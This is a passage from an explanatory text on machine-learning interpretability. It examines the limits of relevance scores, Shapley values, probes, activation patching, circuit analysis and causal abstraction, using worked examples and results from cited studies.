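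The theorem does not apply to linear models because their slope is the same everywhere, so dividing the score by the distance from the reference value gives the correct answer. It also does not apply to plain gradients for extremely small changes, because gradients are not complete. In the income example, the gradients are 1 and −1, which distinguishes the two models. For larger changes, gradients can also fail, because a model may be flat at the actual income and rise steeply at a slightly higher one.

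This worst-case theorem shows that misleading models exist in any sufficiently rich class, but not how often training produces them. If we knew that a particular kind of training always produced models whose outputs rise with income, we could rule out Model 2. But Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on average over a family of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets, so the problem isn't confined to specially constructed functions.

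One clinical-trial study took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. That inference isn't always valid, because increases and decreases in the model's output between the reference value and the actual value can cancel out. Completeness is still useful for dividing up a total, such as the extra £200 on an insurance premium, but you can't tell from the scores how the premium would change if the applicant moved to the next street.

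Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining such a question precisely and querying the model many times to answer it. For the loan applicant, a researcher could run the model with 20 different incomes in the range of interest while keeping everything else fixed. To find out whether an X-ray model uses a watermark, a researcher could vary the watermark and record how much the prediction changes, much as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag.

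Queries also have limits. Testing twenty incomes could miss a narrow dip between two of them, and testing every combination of several inputs quickly requires too many queries. Changing only one input can also create an unrealistic case, such as an applicant with a very high income but the savings typical of a very low one, which raises the problem of unfamiliar inputs again.

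## Do relevance scores describe the data?

Running a loan model with 20 different incomes shows how the model treats income, but not whether income affects repayment. People often use relevance scores to find out whether an input affects the outcome, for example when a biologist looks for the genes behind a disease. A score can correctly describe how the model uses an input and still mislead them about this, even if all the model's predictions are right.

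### Inputs that help without predicting anything

Suppose a microphone records a singer's voice *z* together with the hum *d* of a fan, and a second microphone beside the fan records only the hum. The voice and the hum are independent, and a model has to recover the voice from the two recordings:

*x*₁ = *z* + *d*

*x*₂ = *d*

The perfect model is *f* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, which always equals *z*. When *z* = 1 and *d* = 3, the inputs are 4 and 3. Occlusion, integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley all give scores of 4 and −3 if the reference input is zero, because for a weighted sum each method multiplies an input's weight by its value.

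These scores are faithful to the model. Setting *x*₂ to 0 would change the output from 1 to 4, as its score of −3 implies. But *x*₂ alone carries no information about the voice, so the negative score does not mean that a louder hum goes with quieter singing. Statisticians call *x*₂ a suppressor, an input that is independent of the target but helps a model remove unwanted variation from another input.

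A good model should use a suppressor. If *z* and *d* have the same distribution with mean 0, the best estimate from *x*₁ alone is *x*₁/2, which here gives 2 instead of 1. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, therefore warn against "correcting" a model because an uninformative input has a high score. They mention models that predict reoffending, where it may be desirable to use race or sex purely to remove its influence on the prediction.

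They also favour a stricter rule, under which an input can be important only if it is statistically associated with the target. By that rule *x*₂ should score 0. The rule suits a search for shortcuts, since an input unrelated to the label can't be a shortcut by itself. It is less suitable for inputs that matter in combination. If the label is whether two coins match, neither coin predicts it alone, but both are relevant. Similarly, once we know that *x*₁ is 4, learning that *x*₂ is 3 tells us what *z* is.

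A researcher can at least check whether each high-scoring input is associated with the target in the data. If it isn't, the input may be a suppressor or useful only in combination with other inputs, and its score shouldn't count as evidence that it predicts the target by itself.

### Two kinds of Shapley value

To calculate Shapley values, researchers must decide what the model's output is when only some of the inputs are known. They can fill in the missing inputs with values from the data regardless of the known ones, which breaks any correlation between them. Or they can use only values that occur together with the known ones, which preserves the correlation. Researchers call the first kind of Shapley value "true to the model" and the second "true to the data".

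Suppose *x*₂ is an exact copy of *x*₁, both have a mean of 0, and the model computes *f* = *x*₁. For a case where both inputs equal 1, the average output is 0 when neither input is known and 1 when *x*₁ is known. The two methods disagree about what happens when only *x*₂ is known:

- If we break the correlation, *x*₁ could still have any value, so the average output is 0. Learning *x*₂ never changes the output, and the scores are 1 and 0.
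- If we respect the correlation, *x*₂ = 1 implies that *x*₁ = 1, so the output is 1. Whichever input comes first gets all the credit, and averaging over the two orders gives 0.5 and 0.5.

Many other models give the same outputs on these data, and only the first kind of score distinguishes them:

| Model | Scores with the correlation broken | Scores with the correlation respected |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
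| *x*₂ | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ | 3 and −2 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The argument for breaking the correlation is that an explanation shouldn't credit an input the model ignores. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2022) describes explanations that do this as undeniably bad. An engineer who wants to know what happens if the sensor for *x*₂ fails needs the scores of 1 and 0, because the failure wouldn't affect a model that computes *x*₁. An auditor checking whether a bank's formula uses an applicant's postcode also needs scores computed with the correlation broken.

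Respecting the correlation avoids running the model on cases that never occur, such as *x*₁ = 0 with *x*₂ = 1, where training gives little control over what the model does. A biologist choosing which of two genes to study also has no reason to prefer the one the model happened to use if the other always has the same value. The drawback is that race can get a score even when the model ignores it completely, because race is correlated with inputs the model uses. That score may be a useful warning of indirect discrimination, but it would be false evidence that the formula contains race. Estimating which values occur together is also difficult when there are many inputs.

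Accounting for the correlation doesn't remove the suppressor problem either. In the microphone example, if *z* and *d* again have the same distribution with mean 0, the expected output is 2 when only *x*₁ = 4 is known, 0 when only *x*₂ = 3 is known, and 1 when both are known. Averaging over the two orders gives *x*₁ a score of 1.5 and the suppressor *x*₂ a score of −0.5, which is closer to 0 than before but still not 0.

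### Planting inputs that the model has to use

The networks that McCloskey and colleagues trained on molecules could predict the labels without learning the intended rules. Zhou and colleagues ruled out other ways of predicting the labels by first making the original inputs useless for that task.

They collected 1,200 photographs of each of eight bird species and trained networks to tell two species apart. Before training, they kept each label with probability *r* and switched it otherwise. With *r* = 0.5 the labels are random, so no property of the birds can predict them. They then altered part of every picture with a positive label by adding a watermark, blur or noise, or by changing the brightness or hue. A network that scores far above 50% on held-out pictures must be detecting the alteration.

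Of 100 such trained networks, 70% had an accuracy above 95%. For these networks, nearly all the relevance should fall on the area that the alteration could affect. This applies to unaltered pictures too, because a missing watermark is also evidence about the label.

None of the five attribution methods consistently passed. SHAP did best, but when the right area covered 40% of the picture, it placed on average only 69% of the relevance there, compared with 40% for random scores. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. SHAP also found watermarks more easily when they were more visible, although people need the most help with shortcuts that are hard to see.

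Expecting almost 100% of the relevance to fall on the altered area may be too strict for some alterations. A network may judge whether a patch is unusually bright by comparing it with its surroundings. The surroundings are then suppressors, and a faithful method should give them some relevance. This explanation is less convincing when a method misses a watermark, because a network can recognise a watermark by its shape.

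Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on 12,000 beer reviews. They assigned the labels at random, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The model was over 97% accurate, so it must have been using these articles. It gave them 8.6% of its attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. The articles in the other half were randomly all "a" or all "the". When the useful articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention on average over 11 training runs and the random ones received 12.6%, so a reader couldn't have told from the attention scores which articles mattered.

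The researchers also tested models that select some of the words and predict from those alone. These models nearly always selected the right words in the first test, but in the harder version they sometimes included useless articles. This shows that even when a prediction can depend only on the selected words, some of those words may be irrelevant.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before an audit, developers train a model that has to use a known input and check whether their attribution method finds it. If the method misses the input, they have good reason not to rely on the method for that kind of shortcut. Finding the input is weaker evidence that the method works, because the real shortcut may be less visible than the planted one.

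### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Clark and colleagues asked whether relevance on a watermark shows that the watermark predicts the label. They made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. They trained 25 networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five sets of starting weights.

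The networks trained on the first version had learned a shortcut. Their AUC was 0.923 on held-out pictures from the same version, but it fell to 0.790 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The networks trained on the second version had an AUC of about 0.89 on all three kinds of test data.

The researchers then gave every network the same test pictures with and without the watermark, and applied five attribution methods. They divided the average relevance of the watermark's pixels by the average for the whole picture, so a value of 1 means the watermark was rated no more relevant than the picture as a whole. For comparison, they used two methods that don't depend on a trained model. One was a simple edge detector, which subtracts four times a pixel's value from the sum of its four neighbours' values. The other treated the pixel values themselves as relevance scores. The table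 gives the averages for dog pictures.

| Source of the scores | With the watermark | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, watermark mostly on dogs in training | 1.80 | 1.11 |
| Integrated gradients, watermark equally common on both | 1.64 | 1.04 |
| Integrated gradients, no watermarks in training | 2.31 | 1.20 |
| Edge detector | 1.58 | 1.05 |
| Pixel values | 1.39 | 0.98 |

The relevance was therefore high whether or not the watermark had predicted the label, and it was highest for networks that had never seen a watermark. Across the five methods, the presence of the watermark in the test picture explained 45 to 67% of the variation in this measure. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2 to 3%. The second figure is low partly because the calculation included pictures without the watermark, where a large difference was unlikely. Even so, someone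 looking at a single map would have little chance of telling a network with the shortcut from one without it.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect how much a part of the picture stands out, largely independently of the model. The experiment supports the claim that an input can have high relevance without predicting the label, but it is weaker evidence that the scores are unfaithful to the model. For the networks trained without watermarks, AUC fell from 0.898 to 0.871 when half the test pictures had one, so the watermark evidently affected their outputs. A network trained on the second version might also use the watermark as a suppressor, to recover the appearance of the animal underneath. Comparing each score with how much the watermark changed that network's output would show how much of the relevance was justified.

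The researchers also ignored the signs of the scores, which makes a map depend more on the picture, as with the bird that stayed visible in maps from a randomised network. In a network with the shortcut, the watermark should consistently push the prediction towards "dog", and signed scores might have revealed this.

Another experiment reversed the colour encoding, so that 1 meant dark and 0 meant bright. The pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate, but Gradient SHAP and one version of relevance propagation now gave the watermarked area less relevance than the same area without the watermark. Integrated gradients did so too, except for networks trained without watermarks. A second version of relevance propagation still highlighted the watermark. The choice of reference input probably explains much of this reversal. A reference of zero is black in the usual encoding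 and white in the reversed one, so the light watermark's pixel values went from far above the reference to close to it. Edge detection can't explain the reversal, because the edges were the same in both encodings.

The study challenges the common view that relevance on the source tag was enough to reveal the shortcut in the horse photographs. A map could have highlighted the tag in much the same way even if the classifier hadn't relied on it, so the evidence for the shortcut comes from the edits to the tag. The maps did depend partly on the model, though, since the neural network's maps didn't highlight the tag.

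### When correlated inputs change places

Researchers often average relevance scores over many cases and rank the inputs by importance. If two inputs contain nearly the same information, equally accurate models can yield opposite rankings of them, as the models *x*₁ and *x*₂ did when the inputs were exact copies. This is a form of the underspecification D'Amour and colleagues described, except that the explanations may differ even when the predictions hardly do.

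Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a theorem. They consider three properties that a ranking might have:

- It is faithful if it places one input above another whenever the first has the higher score in the model.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it puts one input above the other in every pair, with no ties.

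Suppose training can produce one model in which input *j* scores higher than input *k*, and another in which *k* scores higher than *j*. A complete ranking must put one of these inputs ahead of the other. If it is faithful to both models, it puts *j* ahead for the first and *k* ahead for the second. But a stable ranking keeps the same order for both models, so no ranking can be complete, faithful and stable.

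The proof is short because it assumes that both models exist. Caraker and colleagues argue that they usually do when two inputs play interchangeable roles in the data. Swapping the two inputs to any model that favours *j* produces a model that favours *k* and has the same expected loss. This theorem concerns differences between models, whereas the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues concerns what can be inferred about a single model from its scores.

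High correlation between two inputs doesn't always make their ranking unstable. Caraker and colleagues retrained a decision-tree model on breast tumour data 50 times with different random seeds. Two measurements with a correlation of 0.98, the worst perimeter and the worst area, had a flip rate (how often their order reversed) of 48%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but a flip rate of only 2%, because one measurement was clearly more important. In data on 32,581 loans, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable. The paper's subtitle, which rules out such rankings whenever inputs are collinear (strongly correlated), is therefore too broad.

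They also surveyed 77 public datasets and trained 20 models on each. In 68% of the datasets, at least one correlated pair had a flip rate above 10%. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% for those with 20 or more. A dataset with hundreds of pairs needs only one unstable pair to count, so 68% is not the share of rankings that are unreliable.

Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains several models with different seeds, averages each input's absolute Shapley values over the models, and reports a tie when the averages are too close to separate. If Δ is the true average difference between two inputs' scores and σ is the standard deviation of that difference from model to model, the number of models needed to get the order right 95% of the time is about

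*M* = 2.71 × σ²/Δ²

This gives 25 models when σ is three times Δ, and about 120 for the perimeter and area measurements. Averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate for that pair only to 29.8%. The paper reports a rate of zero with 50 models, but there were only 50 to draw from, so the rate is probably zero because every average used the same models.

The method also includes a preliminary check with five models, which counts two inputs as distinguishable if their average difference is at least 1.96 standard errors. That threshold is too low for only five models. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 12% of pairs with no true difference would pass, instead of the intended 5%.

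The paper is a preprint by three independent researchers, so its claims need more checking than those of a peer-reviewed paper. They verified the central theorem with the proof-checking software Lean, which is good evidence that the conclusion follows from the assumptions but can't show how often real training satisfies them. The empirical parts are less polished. For example, the paper gives the survey's chance of detecting a flip rate above the threshold as about 60% in one passage and 32% in another.

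They also claim that Shapley values that account for correlations don't avoid the problem when two inputs have equal causal effects and symmetrical roles. That argument works only if the two inputs' scores differ in at least one model. When the inputs are exact copies, these Shapley values are equal in every model, so the scores tie without any averaging over models. Their experiments don't show whether the claim holds for imperfect copies because, as they acknowledge, the software they used doesn't calculate these values exactly.

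An average over models may also fail to describe the model that made a particular decision. In a simulated loan scheme, Caraker and colleagues found that 43.2% of 6,602 rejected applicants would get a different main reason depending on which of 25 models the lender used. Averaging with DASH gave each applicant a stable reason. But a single model rejected the applicant. If that model relied on salary and ignored bonuses, reporting the two as equally important would misdescribe the decision. The lender could instead give the deployed model's reason and disclose that retraining might have produced a different one.

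## Does the model use the information found inside it?

A model can contain information it doesn't use, as Model C did with shape in the circles-and-squares example, and a probe will still find it. A probe may also succeed because it memorised the labels it was trained on. To rule this out, researchers compare the probe with one trained on meaningless labels. To find out whether the model uses the information, they have to change the model's activations and see whether its behaviour changes.

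### Giving the probe a random task

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studies probes that predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can do well by identifying the word and outputting its usual label, even if the activations contain no other information about grammar.

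Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 and keeps that label wherever the word occurs. "Dog" might count as a verb in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is then

accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
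|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real labels, but it was far better at memorising meaningless labels. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised a great deal, because a weighted sum of many numbers can separate a lot of words.

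Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer may have scored higher on accuracy only because it makes individual words easier to recognise.

The random-label score depends on the activations as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.48% on random labels. By that measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite.

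A control has to account for any other cue that could let the probe score well. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover an answer when researchers copy them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one language model and 0.263 for the other.

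### How simple should a probe be?

Hewitt and Liang's results seem to favour simple probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for using the most accurate probe available, however complex it is. They treat probing as a way to estimate how much information an activation R gives about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activation. A probe's expected log loss can't be lower than H(T | R), so a probe with a lower expected loss gives a closer estimate of it. For English parts of speech, H(T) was 3.61 bits, and the best probe on BERT's activations had a loss of 0.23 bits. The activations therefore provide at least about 3.38 bits of information about the part of speech.

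Different sentences almost always produce different activations, so a powerful enough probe could recover the whole sentence from its activations. BERT's activations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. Pimentel and colleagues accept that we would learn only about English from a perfect probe, and nothing about BERT. They suggest studying how easy the information is to extract, but don't offer a way to measure this.

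*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how easily a probe can learn a property from a model's activations. It calculates how many bits it would take to send all the property's labels to someone who already has the activations. The sender transmits a small block of labels, both sides train the same probe on it, and the sender uses that probe to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is 1 bit at 50% and about 0.015 bits at 99%. Both sides then retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far, and the process repeats. If the activations make the property easy to learn, the probe becomes accurate early and the total message is short.

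For one layer of ELMo, a large probe had an accuracy of 97.5% on the real labels and 91.9% on the random ones. The messages took 96 kilobits for the real labels and 515 for the random ones. A second way of calculating the length, which includes the description of the probe itself, gave 85 and 470 kilobits. The difference between real and random labels is much clearer in the message lengths than in the accuracies, and nobody had to choose the right size of probe to see it.

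In practice, the two sides are closer than their arguments suggest. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found that selectivity was highly correlated across probes with a measure based on Pimentel and colleagues' approach, and that the smallest probes weren't always the best by either measure. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues against judging a probe by its accuracy or its complexity alone.

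A better reason to prefer simple probes when studying what a model uses is that the network's next layer also computes weighted sums and simple functions of them, so it can easily use information that a linear probe can read. It is less likely to be able to use information that takes a large separate network to extract. But as Model C shows, a linear probe's success only makes it more plausible that the model uses the information, and doesn't prove that it does.

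### Erasing what the probe found

Amnesic probing tests whether a model's own performance suffers when the information is gone. *Amnesic Probing* did this with BERT, using the following procedure:

1. Train a linear probe to predict a property from the activations.
2. Remove the directions that the probe relies on from every activation.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no probe does more than slightly better than guessing the most common label.
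4. Pass the altered activations to the rest of the model and measure how well it predicts words.
5. Repeat the measurement after removing the same number of random directions.

To remove a direction *w* of length 1 from an activation *z*, the researcher subtracts the part of *z* that lies along it:

*z*′ = *z* − (*w*·*z*)*w*

If *z* is (3, 4) and *w* is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Later layers can't recover the 3 from this activation unless it can be inferred from the remaining numbers.

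BERT could see the words it had to predict in this experiment, so it started with an accuracy of about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Share of most common label | Word prediction, property erased | Word prediction, random directions erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
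| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could detect where phrases begin and end far better than chance, but erasing this information did no damage. Grammatical role was the hardest property to decode, and erasing it did the most damage. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance was about 0.09. Six properties are too few to show that the two are unrelated in general, and the raw accuracies have very different baselines. The phrase boundary result is more convincing because it clearly shows that information can be easy to decode even when the model doesn't need it at that point.

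BERT may still have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. When the researchers hid the words BERT had to predict, as in its original training, erasing information about where phrases end reduced accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, slightly more than the random control did.

The result for grammatical role is harder to interpret because erasing the role took 738 directions. An activation in this version of BERT has only 768 numbers, so little else can have survived. Removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage. When the researchers gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its final layer, accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical role, so the erasure must have removed other useful information too.

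*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with two more precise methods of erasure. Mean projection finds one direction for each label by subtracting the average activation of all other words from the average for words with that label, so it removes 41 directions for grammatical role instead of several hundred. LEACE removes equally few and provably leaves no linear information about the property. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy after each kind of erasure, with the matching random control in brackets.

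| Property | Original method, repeated | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With the original method, random erasure did more damage than targeted erasure for two of the three properties. The repeat used 779 directions for grammatical role and 765 for the 45 parts of speech. The space has only 768 dimensions, so erasing that many random directions removed all or nearly all of it.

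The newer methods give much better evidence that BERT uses all three properties, but they show that the original experiment greatly exaggerated the effects. The loss for grammatical role was 7 to 15 points instead of 87. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues didn't have the data to retest names or phrase boundaries. The original finding about phrase boundaries probably still holds, because the earlier method removed too much information without hurting performance, so it is unlikely to have missed an important effect.

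None of these methods removes information that only a nonlinear probe can read. This limitation can matter, as with the Othello network, whose activations contained the colour of each disc in a form that linear probes could hardly detect.

### Copying activations between prompts

Researchers can also use activation patching, which replaces information inside the model with information from another prompt instead of erasing it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A researcher runs the model on the first, or clean, prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the second, or corrupted, prompt to get a baseline. In a third run, the researcher uses the Colosseum prompt again but replaces one component's activation with the one saved from the Eiffel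 Tower prompt. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information that affects the answer.

The usual measure is the difference between the model's scores for the two answers before it converts them into probabilities. These scores are called logits:

LD = logit("Paris") − logit("Rome")

The normalised effect of the patch is

(LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

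In an invented example, LD is 4 for the clean prompt, −3 for the corrupted one and 0.5 after the patch. The effect is 3.5/7 = 0.5, so the patch has restored half of the difference. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes that the effect can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A negative effect means the patch pushed the answer further towards Rome.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that patching a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the original was necessary. If two components each supply the answer on their own, restoring either one is enough, but corrupting only one changes nothing. If the answer needs both, the results are reversed. A researcher who patches in only one direction could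 therefore miss a component.

Patching can also put the model into a state that no prompt would produce. Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the numbers that represent its key words, instead of swapping in another landmark. Earlier work with noise had suggested that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early-middle layers, with a clear peak in patching's effect around layer 16. Zhang and Nanda found that this peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a swapped subject, where it was hardly noticeable. In a smaller model, noise also made one component seem harmful although earlier evidence indicated that it helps, apparently because the noise had disrupted its normal behaviour.

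They call this evidence tentative, and recommend swapping words because both prompts are then ordinary text. Even then, the patched run combines activations from the prompt about the Colosseum with some from the prompt about the Eiffel Tower. The model may never produce that combination by itself, so its response shows what the component can do, which may not be what it normally does.

### Finding and testing a circuit

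Researchers can patch many components to find the circuit behind a particular behaviour. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, did this in GPT-2 small for unfinished sentences such as "After Mary and John sat down, John passed the salt to", where the next word should be "Mary". The model gave the right name a higher score (logit) than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

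The circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the parts of each layer that copy information from earlier words to later ones. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others use this signal to reduce attention to "John", and a group called name movers then copies the remaining name to the output.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues knock out every head outside it by replacing the head's output with its average over similar sentences with three unrelated names. This keeps information about the sentence's structure but removes the clue that one name appears twice. They use the average rather than zero because later parts of the model may depend on the output's typical value.

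They define three standards for a circuit:

- It is faithful if it performs the task as well as the whole model. If the average logit difference were 3.0 with the circuit alone, for example, the circuit would preserve 84% of the model's 3.56.
- It is complete if it includes every part that the model uses for the task.
- It is minimal if it contains no irrelevant parts.

The circuit did considerably better than a simpler one that was also faithful, but it failed the hardest tests. The 26 heads aren't the whole mechanism, because the researchers left the model's other layers intact, and the model couldn't do the task when they knocked out all of those layers after the first.

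They also found backup name movers, which copy the name to the output only when the regular ones are knocked out. If the regular heads contribute 3 points to the logit difference, and the backups contribute 2 once those heads are gone, knocking out the regular heads lowers the total by only 1 point. This understates their contribution in the intact model. Ordinary patching can also miss heads in this circuit. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the names and patched one head at a time, they detected only one of the three name movers.

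A faithful circuit needn't be the only one. In a model with two heads that each supply the whole answer, a circuit containing either head alone is faithful and minimal but not complete. A researcher who checks only how well the circuit performs won't notice that the other head is missing. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched very small networks trained on logical functions and found many circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, along with several interpretations that fitted the same circuit. Language models are too large to search as thoroughly, but Yavuz's experiments with the *Lion King* question suggest that larger models have the same problem, since separate groups of neurons could often change the same answer.

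### Comparing a network with an algorithm

Causal abstraction tests a complete account of what a network computes. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm and matches each of its intermediate values to part of the network's activations. The researcher then checks whether changing a value in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching activations.

For example, a network that adds three numbers might first add the first two and then add the third. The intermediate sum is 3 for inputs 1, 2 and 3, and 9 for inputs 4, 5 and 7. The researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 3 but replaces the activation matched to the intermediate sum with the same activation from the run on 4, 5 and 7. The algorithm predicts an output of 9 + 3 = 12. If the network instead added the last two numbers first, replacing that sum would give 1 + 12 = 13. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share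 of such swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, point out that this measure compares only the final outputs. They propose four conditions, which they call axioms, that also check the intermediate values. Their conditions use one map that reads the algorithm's values from the network's activations, and another that turns the algorithm's values back into activations. At each step, with a probability of at least 1 − ε:

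- Running only that step, starting from the value read from the network, should give the value that the network contains after the step.
- Running the algorithm from the beginning up to that step should also give that value.
- Writing the result of the single step back into the network shouldn't change its output.
- Writing the result of all the steps so far back into the network shouldn't change its output.

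The conditions on all the steps so far are needed because errors can accumulate. If each of 12 steps is wrong on 1% of inputs, the whole explanation could be wrong on as many as 12%. Researchers can estimate the error rate ε by counting failures on a random sample of inputs. If they find no failures in 1,000 inputs, ε is below about 0.4% with 95% confidence, though only for inputs from the same source.

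Palumbo and colleagues applied the conditions to the earlier analysis of modular addition and to a small network that solves logic puzzles. Each puzzle has ten constraints on five true-or-false variables, and the network has to say whether any assignment of values satisfies them all. They conclude that the first part of the network identifies the constraints and the second part effectively tries the 32 possible assignments.

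A more basic objection is that almost any algorithm can be matched to almost any network if the map between them can be arbitrarily complex. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove this under fairly mild assumptions in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They also obtained perfect interchange intervention accuracy on the Mary-and-John task with language models whose weights were random. Those models couldn't do the task, so the perfect accuracy must have come from the map.

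The dispute about powerful probes also arises here. If every input produces a different activation, a sufficiently complex map can identify the input, compute whatever value the proposed algorithm needs, and output an activation that makes the network give the desired answer. If the maps are unrestricted, any algorithm that gives the same outputs as the network would therefore meet the four conditions, whatever its intermediate steps.

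Researchers can allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. This rules out most misleading matches, but a correct account may fail the test if the network doesn't store the relevant values linearly. They can also fit the same kind of map to an untrained network and report the difference in accuracy, much as Hewitt and Liang subtract the score on random labels. Testing the map on inputs unlike those used to fit it would help too, because a map that has memorised its examples should do badly on them. These checks can make an account much more credible, but a different algorithm might also pass them.

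### Shapley values for dictionary entries

Testing every entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary by intervention takes a lot of computing, so it would be convenient if relevance scores could identify the important ones. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this on GPT-2 small with a dictionary of 32,768 entries for one layer. They trained probes to predict from the entries whether a film review was favourable, and used Shapley values to score how much each entry contributed to a probe's prediction. They then increased each of 116 entries in the language model itself and measured the change in

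logit("wonderful") − logit("awful")

The scores modestly predicted the size of the effects, with rank correlations of 0.256 for a linear probe and 0.279 for one with a hidden layer. They didn't predict the direction, for which the correlations were −0.054 and −0.157, neither statistically significant. Correlations among three attribution methods were much higher, at 0.42 to 0.80, so their agreement was poor evidence that they had found what the model uses.

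The failure to predict direction says less about Shapley values than it seems to, because the researchers averaged each entry's score over 2,000 reviews. For a linear probe, that average is

the entry's weight × (its mean strength in those reviews − its mean strength in the reference reviews)

Both sets of reviews come from the same collection, so the two means differ only by chance. An entry with a weight of 2 and a mean strength of 0.30 gets an average score of −0.02 if the reference mean is 0.31, and +0.02 if it is 0.29. The sign of the average score is therefore close to random even if every individual score is correct. The linear probe's weights, which don't have this problem, predicted the direction with a correlation of 0.410. Scores for individual reviews also predicted it, but weakly, with average correlations between 0.09 and 0.14.

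The scores also explain the probe, while the interventions test GPT-2. A Shapley value could describe the probe perfectly and still fail this test if GPT-2 uses the entry differently or not at all. A failure could therefore mean either that the attribution method is wrong about the probe or that the probe relies on different information from GPT-2. Comparing the scores with the effect of the same interventions on the probe's output would show which explanation is correct.

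## Do features found inside a model beat random controls?

A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of dictionary entries, so some will seem to match almost any concept by chance. Suppose a researcher searches 73,728 entries for one that detects sarcasm, using 100 sentences, half of them sarcastic. If every entry were active on a random half of the sentences, a typical entry would classify about 50 correctly, but the best one would get about 71. That entry's accuracy would fall to about 50% on new sentences.

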